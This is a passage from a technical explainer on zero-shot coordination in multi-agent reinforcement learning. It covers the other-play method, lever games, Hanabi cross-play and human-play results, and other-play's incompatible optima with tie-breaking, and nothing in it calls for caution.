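An alternative to other-play would be to train an agent as a best response to a population of self-play agents. Treutlein and colleagues point out that such an agent would learn to pick at random among the 1-point levers. Self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so choosing it would earn nothing, while any of the others earns 1/9 on average. But two agents trained this way to play with unfamiliar partners also average only 1/9 with each other.

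Modeling the partner's reasoning doesn't help either. Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning, a model of human play in which a level-1 player responds optimally to a partner who acts at random, a level-2 player responds optimally to a level-1 player, and so on. In the lever game, the level-1 player prefers a 1-point lever because its expected payoff is 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the 0.9 lever. The level-2 player then has no reason to pull the 0.9 lever, and neither do players at higher levels. Hu and colleagues conclude that k-level reasoning was bound to fail in such a game, as were the two other approaches they tried, a related model of human reasoning and training a population of agents.

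### Why designers would agree on other-play

The lever game shows that other-play can do better than self-play. Hu and colleagues also argue for other-play more generally, by treating the designers' choice of learning rule as a game. A learning rule takes in a Dec-POMDP and outputs a policy for one agent. A pair of learning rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can raise the expected reward by switching rules while the other keeps theirs. Hu and colleagues claim that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that both using it is the best possible meta-equilibrium.

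The proof relies on the task having no labels, which means a learning rule must be equally likely to output each relabeled version $\phi(\pi)$ of a policy. Other-play produces the mixture with the highest return among those that can result.

Suppose one designer's rule leads to the joint policy $\pi$ and the other's leads to $\rho$. Neither designer can tell which relabeled version the other will end up with, so on average the two agents score as much as the symmetrized policies $\Psi(\pi)^1$ and $\Psi(\rho)^2$ would. Every symmetry leaves both of these policies unchanged, so together they form a symmetry-equivariant joint policy, whichever rules the designers used. Its return cannot exceed the best return of any equivariant policy, which equals the highest other-play value. If both designers use other-play and it has a single best policy, they reach that value, so no other pair of rules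 can do better and neither designer can gain by switching.

"Best" means the best that designers can do without labels. Two agents would earn 1 rather than 0.9 if they both pulled the same 1-point lever, but without labels no rule can ensure that they choose the same one.

Treutlein and colleagues state the designers' problem formally as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the task, with the states, actions, observations and agents numbered at random, and trains a joint policy on it with an algorithm of their choice. The game then translates the trained policies back into the original numbering, takes one agent from each designer, and gives every designer the return that these agents achieve together. The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm that all the designers should use. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the payoff of this game is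 the average return of the symmetrized policies, a step that Hu and colleagues had justified only informally.

The argument needs a further step if symmetries may swap the agents. Combining one agent's half of a swap-symmetric joint policy with the other agent's half of another does not usually produce a swap-symmetric joint policy, so the bound on what a deviating designer can earn no longer applies. Treutlein and colleagues prove the missing step by contradiction. Suppose that $\sigma$ is the best algorithm for two designers in interchangeable seats to share, but that one of them could gain by switching alone to another algorithm. Now let each designer switch with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. With probability about $2\varepsilon$, exactly one switches and the team gains. Both switch with probability $\varepsilon^2$, which is too rare to cancel the gain. Sharing this mixture would therefore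 be better than sharing $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ is best.

This proves that the best shared algorithm is an equilibrium, but not that it beats every arrangement in which the designers choose different algorithms. In the game that pays 1 for choosing different actions, the players could earn 1 instead of 1/7 if one always took the first action and the other always took the second. But since their positions are interchangeable, they would have to agree beforehand on who takes which action.

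### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on five assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

The designers must share an algorithm. In the lever game, the expected rewards for two designers who choose between other-play and self-play are:

| | other-play | self-play |
|---|---|---|
| **other-play** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **self-play** | 0 | 1/9 |

An other-play agent gets no reward with a self-play partner, because it pulls a lever that the partner never pulls. It is therefore also a meta-equilibrium for both designers to use self-play, since a designer who switched alone would lower the expected reward from 1/9 to 0. The designers have to coordinate on a method too, which they do by agreeing on one in advance. The argument doesn't show that other-play will do well with partners who never joined such an agreement, including humans, so whether it helps with them has to be tested by experiment.

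The designers must also have no shared labels, because this makes all the relabeled versions of a policy equally likely. If they could both recognize "lever 3", they could agree to pull it and earn 1, and other-play would earn them 0.1 less per game. The loss is larger for the two robots in a country where everyone keeps right. They could use this rule to earn 2, but other-play has them slow down and earn 1.

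Labels can also get into an experiment by accident. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a lever game for large language models, which need numbered levers to say which one they want. Players could coordinate on the numbers themselves, so each player sees the levers in its own random numbering, an idea inspired by the other-play objective. Each player's numbering stays fixed throughout a game, so players can still learn from which levers matched in earlier rounds.

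Other-play also needs a complete list of the symmetries. If some are missing, training can still reward choices that a partner has no way to predict. If the list contains only the relabeling that changes nothing, other-play becomes self-play. Adding false symmetries also does harm. If the list for the lever game wrongly treated the 0.9 lever as interchangeable with the others, the relabelings would spread each player's choice evenly over all ten levers. The players would match on each lever one time in a hundred, for an average reward of 0.099 instead of 0.9. Hu and colleagues assume that the algorithm receives the right list, and a serious objection to the method is that it may not be possible to supply one for a realistic task.

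The learner must not favour any of several equivalent policies, because other-play gives them all the same value. When all ten levers pay 1, every policy has an other-play value of 0.1, including "always pull lever 1". Suppose that a quirk in the code makes every run settle on lever 1. Agents from these runs match every time in cross-play and earn 1. Agents from two designers who had numbered the levers separately would earn only 0.1 on average. The random numbering in the label-free coordination game removes this kind of bias, but most experiments use the same numbering for every run.

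Treutlein and colleagues prove that ordinary cross-play scores measure success in the label-free problem if the learner is unbiased, meaning that renumbering the task renumbers the policies it learns but has no other effect on how likely each one is. They conjecture that randomly initialized neural networks satisfy this condition if each action and observation has its own input or output and the training procedure treats all of these alike. Being unbiased does not make a method good at coordination, since self-play can be unbiased too.

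Indifference also causes a practical problem, because a learner can end up with any of many policies that differ only in ways that do not affect their other-play value. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a bonus for random action choices, partly so that agents choose evenly among actions when the choice makes no difference.

Finally, other-play must have a single best policy, counting policies as one if the symmetrizer turns them into the same policy. Otherwise, two designers could each choose an optimal policy and their agents might still fail to coordinate. If the unusual lever paid exactly 1/9, always pulling it would be just as good as picking at random among the other nine, but an agent that did one would earn nothing with an agent that did the other. Even a slight change in that payoff would break the tie, but Treutlein and colleagues show that other ties survive such changes, and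 that Hu and colleagues' proof fails in those cases.

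## How other-play did in Hanabi, with agents and with people

A program can compute the other-play objective exactly in the lever game, but Hanabi is far too large for that. Hu and colleagues therefore had to train agents to find out whether shuffling the colours separately for each player would stop the agents from inventing private codes. They used the 120 colour permutations as the symmetries, and tested the agents with one another and then with people.

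### Four training methods, twelve agents each

Hu and colleagues combined other-play with the simplified action decoder (SAD), which at the time had the best self-play results of any reinforcement learning method in Hanabi. During training, agents sometimes make a random move to explore. SAD also shows the partner the move the agent would otherwise have made, so that exploration does not obscure what its moves normally mean. Some agents also trained on an auxiliary task, predicting whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

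This gives four methods: SAD alone, SAD with other-play, SAD with the auxiliary task, and SAD with both. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained networks of four shapes. Every network had two recurrent layers, which carry information from one turn to the next. The shapes differed in whether one or two ordinary layers came before the recurrent layers, and in whether there was a shortcut around the recurrent layers. Training each shape with three seeds produced 12 agents per method. Each pairing of two agents from the same method played 10,000 games. The last column of the table leaves out the agent that did worst in cross-play.

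| | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| **SAD + other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| **SAD + auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| **SAD + both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods did about equally well in self-play, so other-play barely lowered the agents' scores there. The approaching robots had to give up half their return to avoid favouring a side, but a Hanabi team evidently gains very little from a code that treats the colours differently. Agents trained without other-play or the auxiliary task scored 24 with their own partners but 2.52 with each other.

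The last column also shows how the failures were distributed. Twelve agents form 132 pairings if the order of play counts, and 110 remain when one agent is removed. For SAD with other-play, the worst agent's average over its 22 pairings must therefore have been

$$\frac{132 \times 15.32 - 110 \times 18.28}{22} \approx 0.5.$$

One of the twelve agents could not play with any of the others, while the other eleven averaged more than 18 with each other. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the worst agent trained with only the auxiliary task, and about 20 for the worst agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task. Scores this close to zero suggest that a team forfeited its points when it lost its third life.

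The evidence for other-play is strongest in the first two rows, where it raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points. The auxiliary task, which makes no use of symmetries, raised them by 15 points on its own. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally establish. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task gained another 4.4 points, but only 1.4 if each method's worst agent is left out. Most of that gain comes from avoiding one complete failure among twelve agents, and with so few agents this could be partly luck.

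### The conventions that survived

Other-play helped most with the simplest networks, which had one ordinary layer and no shortcut and cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Hu and colleagues found that more complicated networks developed strategies that differed from one another, and their cross-play scores fell. A likely reason is that a larger network can represent more strategies, and shuffling the colours removes only those that treat colours differently. Bard and colleagues had made a similar guess about Rainbow. Hu and colleagues used only three seeds for each network shape and did not test the explanation separately.

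Hu and colleagues recorded how each agent responded to its partner's previous move over 1,000 games of self-play. In each group, they compared the agent that had the best cross-play score with its worst partner. Among the plain SAD agents, one hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". Codes like this disappeared with other-play. The best agent trained with SAD and other-play used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to keep a card, or followed them with a rank hint that made the card's identity clear. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

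That agent's worst partner still had a private code. It used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Like Rainbow's rank convention, this code treats all colours alike, so shuffling them cannot disrupt it. The list of symmetries could not have included exchanges of card positions either, since a hand keeps its cards in the order the player drew them.

The two agents play very badly together. Suppose the better one hints "red" because its partner should keep a red 5. The partner plays its fifth card instead, and if that card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses a life. Three such hints can end the game. The partner is probably also the agent that averaged about 0.5 with everybody. Colour-blind codes like this explain some of what other-play left unsolved. Treutlein and colleagues later found another reason, which is that other-play can have several equally good solutions that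 are incompatible with each other.

Agents with a good cross-play score may still use such codes. Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents, and the agents in each population learned by playing with each other. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The two populations used colour hints in very different ways, and both broke the colour symmetry. They could still play together because they seldom gave colour hints. Hu and colleagues found these agents hard for people to play with, and caution that their scores are not directly comparable with those of the 12 agents in the main experiment, whose settings varied more.

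K-level reasoning, which cannot solve the lever game, did much worse than other-play in Hanabi. Its best cross-play score in ten levels was 6.87, and its scores went up and down from one level to the next. A variant in which each agent responds to all lower levels never passed 2.5 in cross-play, and training five levels took several days. Agents trained with SAD and other-play reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours.

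The 2020 scores are now mostly of historical interest. For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues list cross-play scores of 23.76 for off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret moves without relying on conventions, and 24.30 for a later extension, off-team learning. They reached 24.45 with ordinary training adjusted to keep action choices more random. These scores come from agents that differ only in their seed, which is an easier test than pairing four network shapes, so the lead over the 2020 score of 22.07 may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Even so, 24.45 leaves little room for improvement, because some decks make a perfect 25 impossible.

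### Twenty players from a board game club

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether people could play with these agents, and cross-play among agents is only an easier substitute for testing that. They recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot.

Hu and colleagues chose both bots by their cross-play scores. The other-play bot scored highest among the agents trained with SAD, other-play and the auxiliary task, and the self-play bot was a published SAD agent. They told the players nothing about the bots' strategies or training, and alternated which bot came first. Because some decks are much harder than others, two different people played each deck, one with each bot.

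The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and in 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on 3, and tied on 2. Hu and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.004 for a result at least this favorable to the other-play bot if both bots were equally likely to win a deck. That value matches a test that ignores the ties, and counting them against the other-play bot would raise it to about 0.02.

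These averages include points from lost games, which score 0 under the published rules. The other-play bot would still have the higher average under those rules. Its teams scored 315 points over 20 games, and at most 24 could have come from each of the nine they lost. The 11 games they survived therefore earned at least 99 points, which gives an average between 4.95 and 13.75 over all 20 games. The self-play bot's average could be at most 3.75, because its teams survived only three games.

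For comparison, an earlier agent, hand-coded to play well with people, averaged about 15. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of people on the website hanab.live averaged 17. Such figures are only a rough guide to how well people play, because Bard and colleagues noticed that people online often abandon a game when a perfect score becomes impossible, which biases the records.

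The test was limited to 20 games per bot and one bot per method, and it included no experts. Each person played with each bot only once, so the test did not measure whether people could learn to play with either. Hu and colleagues also trained the other-play bot themselves and chose it from several network shapes, but they downloaded the self-play bot. The difference in score may therefore not be due to other-play alone.

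The self-play bot's poor results with people are more surprising given how well it played with other agents. It scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it lost 17 of its 20 games with people. High cross-play scores between seeds therefore do not guarantee good play with people.

### A rule-based rival

An other-play agent that beats a self-play agent may still be a poor partner. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, a 2021 paper by Siu, Peña and colleagues, compared an other-play bot with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules and scores about 23 in self-play. Hengyuan Hu, the first author of the 2020 paper, supplied the other-play bot, which had trained with SAD and the auxiliary task. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each bot without knowing which was which, and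 rated the bots in questionnaires.

The two bots' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This does not prove that the bots were equally good, because the study had only 29 participants and Siu and colleagues, unlike Hu and colleagues, did not give the two bots matching decks. Scores improved from the first set of three games to the second, so people were still learning.

However, when Siu and colleagues asked people questions such as which bot they trusted more, understood better, or thought played better, they favoured SmartBot on every question except the one about mental effort, where they were split. The 10 participants who rated themselves less experienced judged the two bots about equally, while the 19 more experienced players judged the other-play bot much more harshly.

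Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play bot, one of them twice, yet all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play bot and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant gave up on the other-play bot after it ignored several hints, saying, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Siu and colleagues point out that other-play assumes a partner who has also prepared to meet a stranger. But Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong, so experts expect hints to have particular meanings. Learning to avoid arbitrary codes doesn't teach a bot the ones people use. This explanation fits the split between experts and novices, although the experiment did not test it directly.

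Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, returned to the question with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two bots, drawn from a set of eight that included SmartBot, an other-play agent, and three agents trained with off-belief learning. This time people rated the other-play agent and SmartBot about equally as teammates. Most participants came from a university's general volunteer pool. If few of them were Hanabi experts, the result agrees with what the novices said in 2021. The agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, which shows that people do not dislike learned agents as such.

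People gave the other-play agent low ratings even though it was the best of the eight bots at playing with unfamiliar AI agents. It averaged 16.40 with partners from other training methods, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for off-belief learning. Several of those partners were also built on SAD, which may have helped it. Once Siu and colleagues excluded a bot that moved at random, the bots' scores with other methods' agents did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. People's own scores with a bot correlated only weakly with their ratings, at 0.20.

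People reacted strongly to moves that looked senseless. Participants could press a button when they found their partner's last move questionable. When a bot had just played a card, 43% of the presses were for a card it should already have known was unplayable. The other-play agent made this mistake on about 1.2% of its turns, tied for the highest rate among the eight agents. Siu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain its ratings. But it cannot be the main reason, because two of the off-belief agents made the mistake on about 1.0% of turns and were much better liked.

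### Imitations of human players

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins called human proxies. They trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from the imitated style. The people in these games followed the H-Group conventions, a written collection of strategies popular on the site. Each method in the challenge plays 1,000 games with the proxies, and a lost game scores 0.

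| | Mean, two players | Median, two players | Mean, three players | Median, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| **Other-play** | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |

Other-play again did better than self-play, by almost 4 points with two players and more than 6 with three. Its medians are much higher than its means, which indicates that it played many games well but lost a good number outright. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that other-play does not coordinate successfully with human-like partners. Off-belief learning, which also uses no human data, came close to the two-player proxies' own average of 22.76.

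These results probably understate what other-play can do. Dizdarević and colleagues gave their other-play agent a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier turns, while the agents in the 2020 experiment had recurrent layers. The off-belief agent, which used weights published by its developers, also had recurrent layers. Forkel and colleagues found that Hanabi agents without memory struggle to work out what a partner means and rely on specialized conventions instead. The score of 13.91 is also not comparable with the board game players' 15.75, which came from games with people and counted the points from lost games. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need to be validated in games with people.

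So far, agents that learn from records of human play have done better with people than other-play agents have. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two such agents joined a pool of anonymous players and, with a range of unfamiliar partners, outscored human experts who had each played more than 500 hours of Hanabi. The advantage seemed to come mainly from games with less experienced players, although the groups were small and the margins of error were wide. Experts playing with other experts still scored clearly higher than the agents.

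## When other-play has several incompatible optima

The argument that two designers should both use other-play works only if other-play has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game in which it has two. In this game, two designers can each find an optimal other-play policy and still get agents that, on average, do no better together than random agents.

### Repeating or switching

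In the two-stage lever game, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds, earning 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch. Under other-play, they can match in the first round only by chance, with probability one half. If they do match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching.

If they did not match, the best they can do is choose at random again, which earns 0 on average. Both plans are therefore worth

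$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Treutlein and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher other-play value. The highest other-play value is the highest return of any symmetry-equivariant policy, so it is enough to consider those. Here the symmetries include the one that swaps the players. An equivariant policy must pull each lever with probability ½ in the first round, and it cannot earn more than 1 in the second round after a match. After a mismatch, both players must repeat their own lever with the same probability $p$, because nothing distinguishes one player from the other. They match only if one repeats and the other switches, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, so the second round pays on average

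$$4p(1-p) - 1 = -(1-2p)^2.$$

This is never more than 0, and it equals 0 only at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. (The published proof gives 0 for every $p$, but the slip does not affect the result.)

Now pair a player who repeats with one who switches. After a match in the first round, they always pull different levers, so together they earn

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Training with random relabelings never reveals that two optimal plans are incompatible, because the relabeled partner always follows the same plan as the policy being trained. When Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with other-play, 163 learned one plan and 157 learned the other.

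If a method learns to repeat in a fraction $r$ of its runs, two independent runs follow different plans with probability $2r(1-r)$, and their average return is $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2r(1-r)$. At $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$ this is 0, the same as players would earn on average by pulling levers at random in both rounds. The claim that neither designer can gain by switching methods is also false. If other-play learned to repeat in nine runs out of ten, two designers who used it would average 0.32, but one of them could raise this to 0.4 by switching to a method that always repeats.

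Changing the rewards does not remove the tie as long as the levers stay alike. If the reward for a match were 5, for instance, the expected return of both plans would rise equally.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this could explain why agents trained with SAD and other-play scored over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. If so, the gap comes from a flaw in the objective rather than a failure of training. The agent that read any colour hint as "play your fifth card" fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that its strategy, or those of the agents it failed with, was optimal for other-play.

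### Adding levers

The tie disappears with a third lever, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, explain. Suppose that a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they do, only repeating is sure to work, because there are two other levers and no way to tell them apart. Players who both switched would match only half the time. If they did not match in the first round, one lever remains that neither has pulled, and both can move to it. The players therefore always match in the second round, and the game is worth

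$$J = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

With the same rewards, the best expected return in the two-lever game is only 5/4. A third lever makes a match in the first round less likely, but the players gain more in the second round than they lose in the first.

The unused lever is the only good choice after a mismatch because the players are interchangeable. If they could tell which of them was player 1, both moving to player 1's lever or both moving to player 2's lever would work just as well. Muglich and colleagues count only the six permutations of the levers as symmetries, and these alone would leave all three options tied. But their agents share one set of learned action values, which removes the tie as long as an agent can't tell which player it is.

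Muglich and colleagues also note that off-belief learning fails in this game. Its agents interpret past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, and end up choosing levers at random.

With four levers, two strategies are again tied, this time after the players pull different levers. Both players can choose at random between the two levers they have pulled, or both can choose between the two they have not. Either way, they match half the time. But if one player chooses between the used levers and the other between the unused ones, they never match.

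Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020), in *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games*, studied when several strategies tie for optimal in a related game, where two players repeatedly pick from several indistinguishable choices until they match. Their example is two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way and blocking each other. As in other-play with interchangeable players, a strategy may not depend on the names of the choices or of the players. They prove that the strategy with the shortest expected time to a match is unique for every number of choices except four. With two choices, both players keep choosing at random and match in two rounds on average. With three, players who miss both move to the unused choice, and they match in 1⅔ rounds on average. With four, there are infinitely many optimal strategies.

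Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the difficulty of settling on one of several optimal strategies a "meta-coordination problem". They agree with Goyal and Janssen that solving it requires a convention. They argue that rational players should adopt the best strategy when it is unique.

Which other-play strategy is optimal, and whether it is the only one, depends on the details of the game. In Kuusisto and Rönnholm's version, play stops at the first match, so players never have to decide whether to repeat a matching choice or switch. The length of the game also matters. Suppose two players choose among five levers and pick different ones in the first round. If only one round remains, choosing between the two used levers is better, because they match half the time, compared with a third of the time if they choose among the three unused ones. If play continues until they match, the unused levers are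 better, because a second miss leaves just one unused lever, on which the players are certain to match.

### The label-free coordination game in detail

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play can be suboptimal in their label-free coordination game. In this game, each designer trains agents on a privately numbered copy of the task, the game translates the resulting policies back into one numbering, and one agent from each designer then plays. It matters for the proof that an algorithm may output a different joint policy each time it runs, and that the game picks a translation at random if several preserve the rules.

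The two players' levers can also be numbered differently. In one copy of the two-stage lever game, the second player's lever numbers are swapped, so the players match when one pulls lever 1 and the other pulls lever 2. A designer can work this out from the rewards, but cannot know which numbers the other designer's copy uses for the same levers.

If the designers choose algorithms $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and obtain the joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, their payoff is

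$$U(\sigma_A, \sigma_B) = \mathbb{E}\big[J\big(f_A(\pi_A)^1, f_B(\pi_B)^2\big)\big],$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the random translations. The expected value covers the numberings, the translations and any randomness in the algorithms. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single algorithm $\sigma$ with the highest $U(\sigma, \sigma)$.

The payoff depends only on the symmetrized policies, so a designer can learn any of several equivalent policies without changing it. The choice matters when designers learn policies with different symmetrized versions, such as repeating and switching.

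Treutlein and colleagues' theorem applies to any algorithm that always learns one of these two plans, up to relabeling, and has some chance of learning each. Every such algorithm maximizes the other-play objective, but none is optimal in the label-free problem. If the designers end up with different plans with probability $\beta$, their payoff is

$$U(\sigma, \sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta = \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta,$$

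while an algorithm that always learns to repeat earns ½.

The theorem also covers a deterministic algorithm if it learns to repeat on one numbering and to switch on another. The designers therefore cannot solve the problem by sharing a random seed. Two designers who use the same seed on differently numbered copies of the game give their learners different data, and Treutlein and colleagues expect this to have much the same effect as changing the seed.

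### Other-play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues propose that the designers agree on a rule, called a tie-breaking function, for choosing among policies that are equally good under other-play. The function gives each policy a score from 0 to 1 and must meet three conditions. Some optimal policy must have the highest score, policies may share a score only if they are equivalent, and a policy's score must not depend on the numbering used in its designer's copy of the task. Other-play with tie-breaking learns the highest-scoring policy among those that maximize the other-play objective.

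They prove that this algorithm is optimal in the label-free problem. All the designers arrive at equivalent policies, so their agents earn the highest other-play value, and no other shared algorithm earns more. Using this algorithm is also an equilibrium, so no designer has a reason to switch alone.

The designers could use many rules to choose among the optima. They could choose the policy that makes the players' actions most strongly correlated, which in the two-stage lever game means repeating. They could also train many policies and choose the kind that comes up most often, but this would be unreliable in the lever game because training produces repeating and switching almost equally often.

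Treutlein and colleagues propose a general method that scores policies using a neural network with random weights. Each designer trains $K$ policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. To score a policy, the designer records 2,048 episodes of it playing with randomly drawn symmetries, as in other-play training. The designer then removes the labels from each record by renumbering the actions in order of first appearance. For example, pulling lever 2 and then lever 1 gives the record 0, 1, as does pulling lever 1 and then lever 2. Pulling the same lever twice gives 0, 0.

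The network turns each stripped record, together with the rewards, into a number. The policy's score is the average of these numbers over all the episodes and both orderings of the players. The network is untrained, and its numbers don't measure how good a plan is. Like a hash function, it only has to give the same output for the same input, so all the designers must build it from the same random seed. Sharing a seed fails for training but works here because the network only gets records without labels.

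Treutlein and colleagues tested the method on the two-stage lever game and on a longer one, the asymmetric lever game. For each game, they trained 320 policies and divided them into ten sets of 32, each representing one designer who used $K$ of the policies in that set. They repeated the tests with 20 different scoring networks. The table gives the average cross-play return between designers.

| Policies per designer ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Best possible |
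|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-stage lever game** | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Asymmetric lever game** | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

With one policy, a designer has nothing to choose between, so the first column shows ordinary other-play. The other scores depend mainly on whether a designer's $K$ policies include the plan the network prefers. If each plan comes up in half of all runs, a designer misses the preferred one with probability $2^{-K}$, which is ¼ for two policies. Two designers then choose different plans with probability $2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{3}{8}$ and should average $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{8} = 0.125$, close to the 0.14 in the table. With eight policies, a designer almost never misses the preferred plan.

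Tie-breaking therefore works in both games, but they are tiny, and training for them took only about three days on a 2017 laptop. In Hanabi, a designer would have to train many large agents, and the policies might not fall into a few clearly separate groups. All ten designers also used the same numbering of the game, so the tests don't directly show that the scores would stay the same if the numbering changed.

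The plan that the network scores highest is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues think it reasonable for players to repeat an action that has just worked, but only 4 of their 20 scoring networks scored repeating higher than switching. With the other 16, the designers coordinated perfectly on switching.

### A game with no sensible optimum

In the two-stage lever game, a better rule could at least select the sensible plan, but Treutlein and colleagues designed the asymmetric lever game so that no sensible plan is available to other-play.

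This game has two players, three levers and three rounds, and the players see each other's previous move. In each of the first two rounds, they earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. These rounds are the two-stage lever game with a useless third lever. In the last round, they earn 1 if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does, and 0 otherwise.

The last round requires no coordination, but it gives the players different jobs, so no symmetry swaps them. After a mismatch in the first round, interchangeable players could only choose at random again, but these players can be certain to match if player 1 repeats and player 2 switches, or the reverse. After a match, they can still either both repeat or both switch, so there are four optimal plans. Each plan earns 0 on average in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 2.

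Two agents whose plans differ only after a match, or only after a mismatch, earn 1 together. If their plans differ in both cases, they never match in the second round and earn 0. All four plans appeared in the 320 runs. In the most common plan, which appeared in 44% of runs, player 2 switches after a mismatch and both players repeat after a match. The least common plan appeared in 16%, so a designer who trains eight policies would miss it about a quarter of the time. This helps explain why the asymmetric game needed more policies than the other one.

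Treutlein and colleagues object that nothing in the first two rounds indicates which player should switch. They would prefer a policy that chooses at random after a mismatch, as the players do in the two-stage lever game. If its players also repeat their choices after a match, this policy earns 0 in the first round, ½ in the second and 1 in the third, or 1.5 in total. That is less than 2, so neither other-play nor any optimal algorithm for the label-free problem learns it. Tie-breaking cannot help, because it chooses only among policies that are optimal under other-play. Yet 1.5 is well above the 0.90 that ordinary other-play agents earned with each other.

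The original version of other-play has this difficulty even in the two-stage game, because Hu and colleagues' symmetries never swap the players. The players could then settle in advance who gives way after a mismatch, and there would again be four optimal plans, each worth 1.

### What designers should be free to share

Although other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free problem, Treutlein and colleagues conclude that it is not a satisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination. The setting was meant to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices made in advance, and Hu and colleagues tried to ensure this by removing the names of states and actions. But designers who can agree on any algorithm can build arbitrary choices into it without using names. A random scoring network is such a choice, and using one to break ties earns the highest possible payoff in the label-free problem.

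They accept that tie-breaking could be useful when some pre-arrangement is possible. A central authority might recommend a tie-breaking function to every designer, so that they could coordinate on many tasks without training together or sharing labels. Designers may also share natural biases, such as a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating.

Treutlein and colleagues want to forbid shared seeds, parameters and code in zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree only on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, and then each writes their own version and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. They could agree to "prefer to repeat what has worked", but not on a scoring network, because it depends on a particular seed.

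Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, so they have no formal version of this proposal. For example, their training adds a bonus for random action choices, with an entropy coefficient of 0.5. The bonus seems to be an idea and the coefficient a detail, but a method may work only for some values of the coefficient.

Another approach would be to change what counts as a symmetry. If a relabeling could swap the levers in the second round alone, it would turn repeating into switching, and the two plans would no longer be separate optima. But the players would then have no way to use a match from the first round, which is the flaw in applying Harsanyi and Selten's symmetries to such games. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid the need for tie-breaking and still let players coordinate as well as possible.

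In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) question a different assumption of the label-free game, that each designer gets an exact copy of the task apart from its numbering and knows that the others do too. Real tasks are often hard to specify fully and correctly. In their version, each designer sees only a noisy description of the task, but the designers share knowledge of how likely each possible task is and how the noise arises. Anwar and colleagues train agents on many tasks drawn this way and report that the agents can coordinate well with new partners even without common knowledge of the exact task.

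### Testing different implementations

If designers may share only high-level ideas, the usual test, which varies only the random seed, may be too easy. Having several teams write each method from scratch would be too expensive, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues simulated the differences between implementations by changing the details of a single program (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026).

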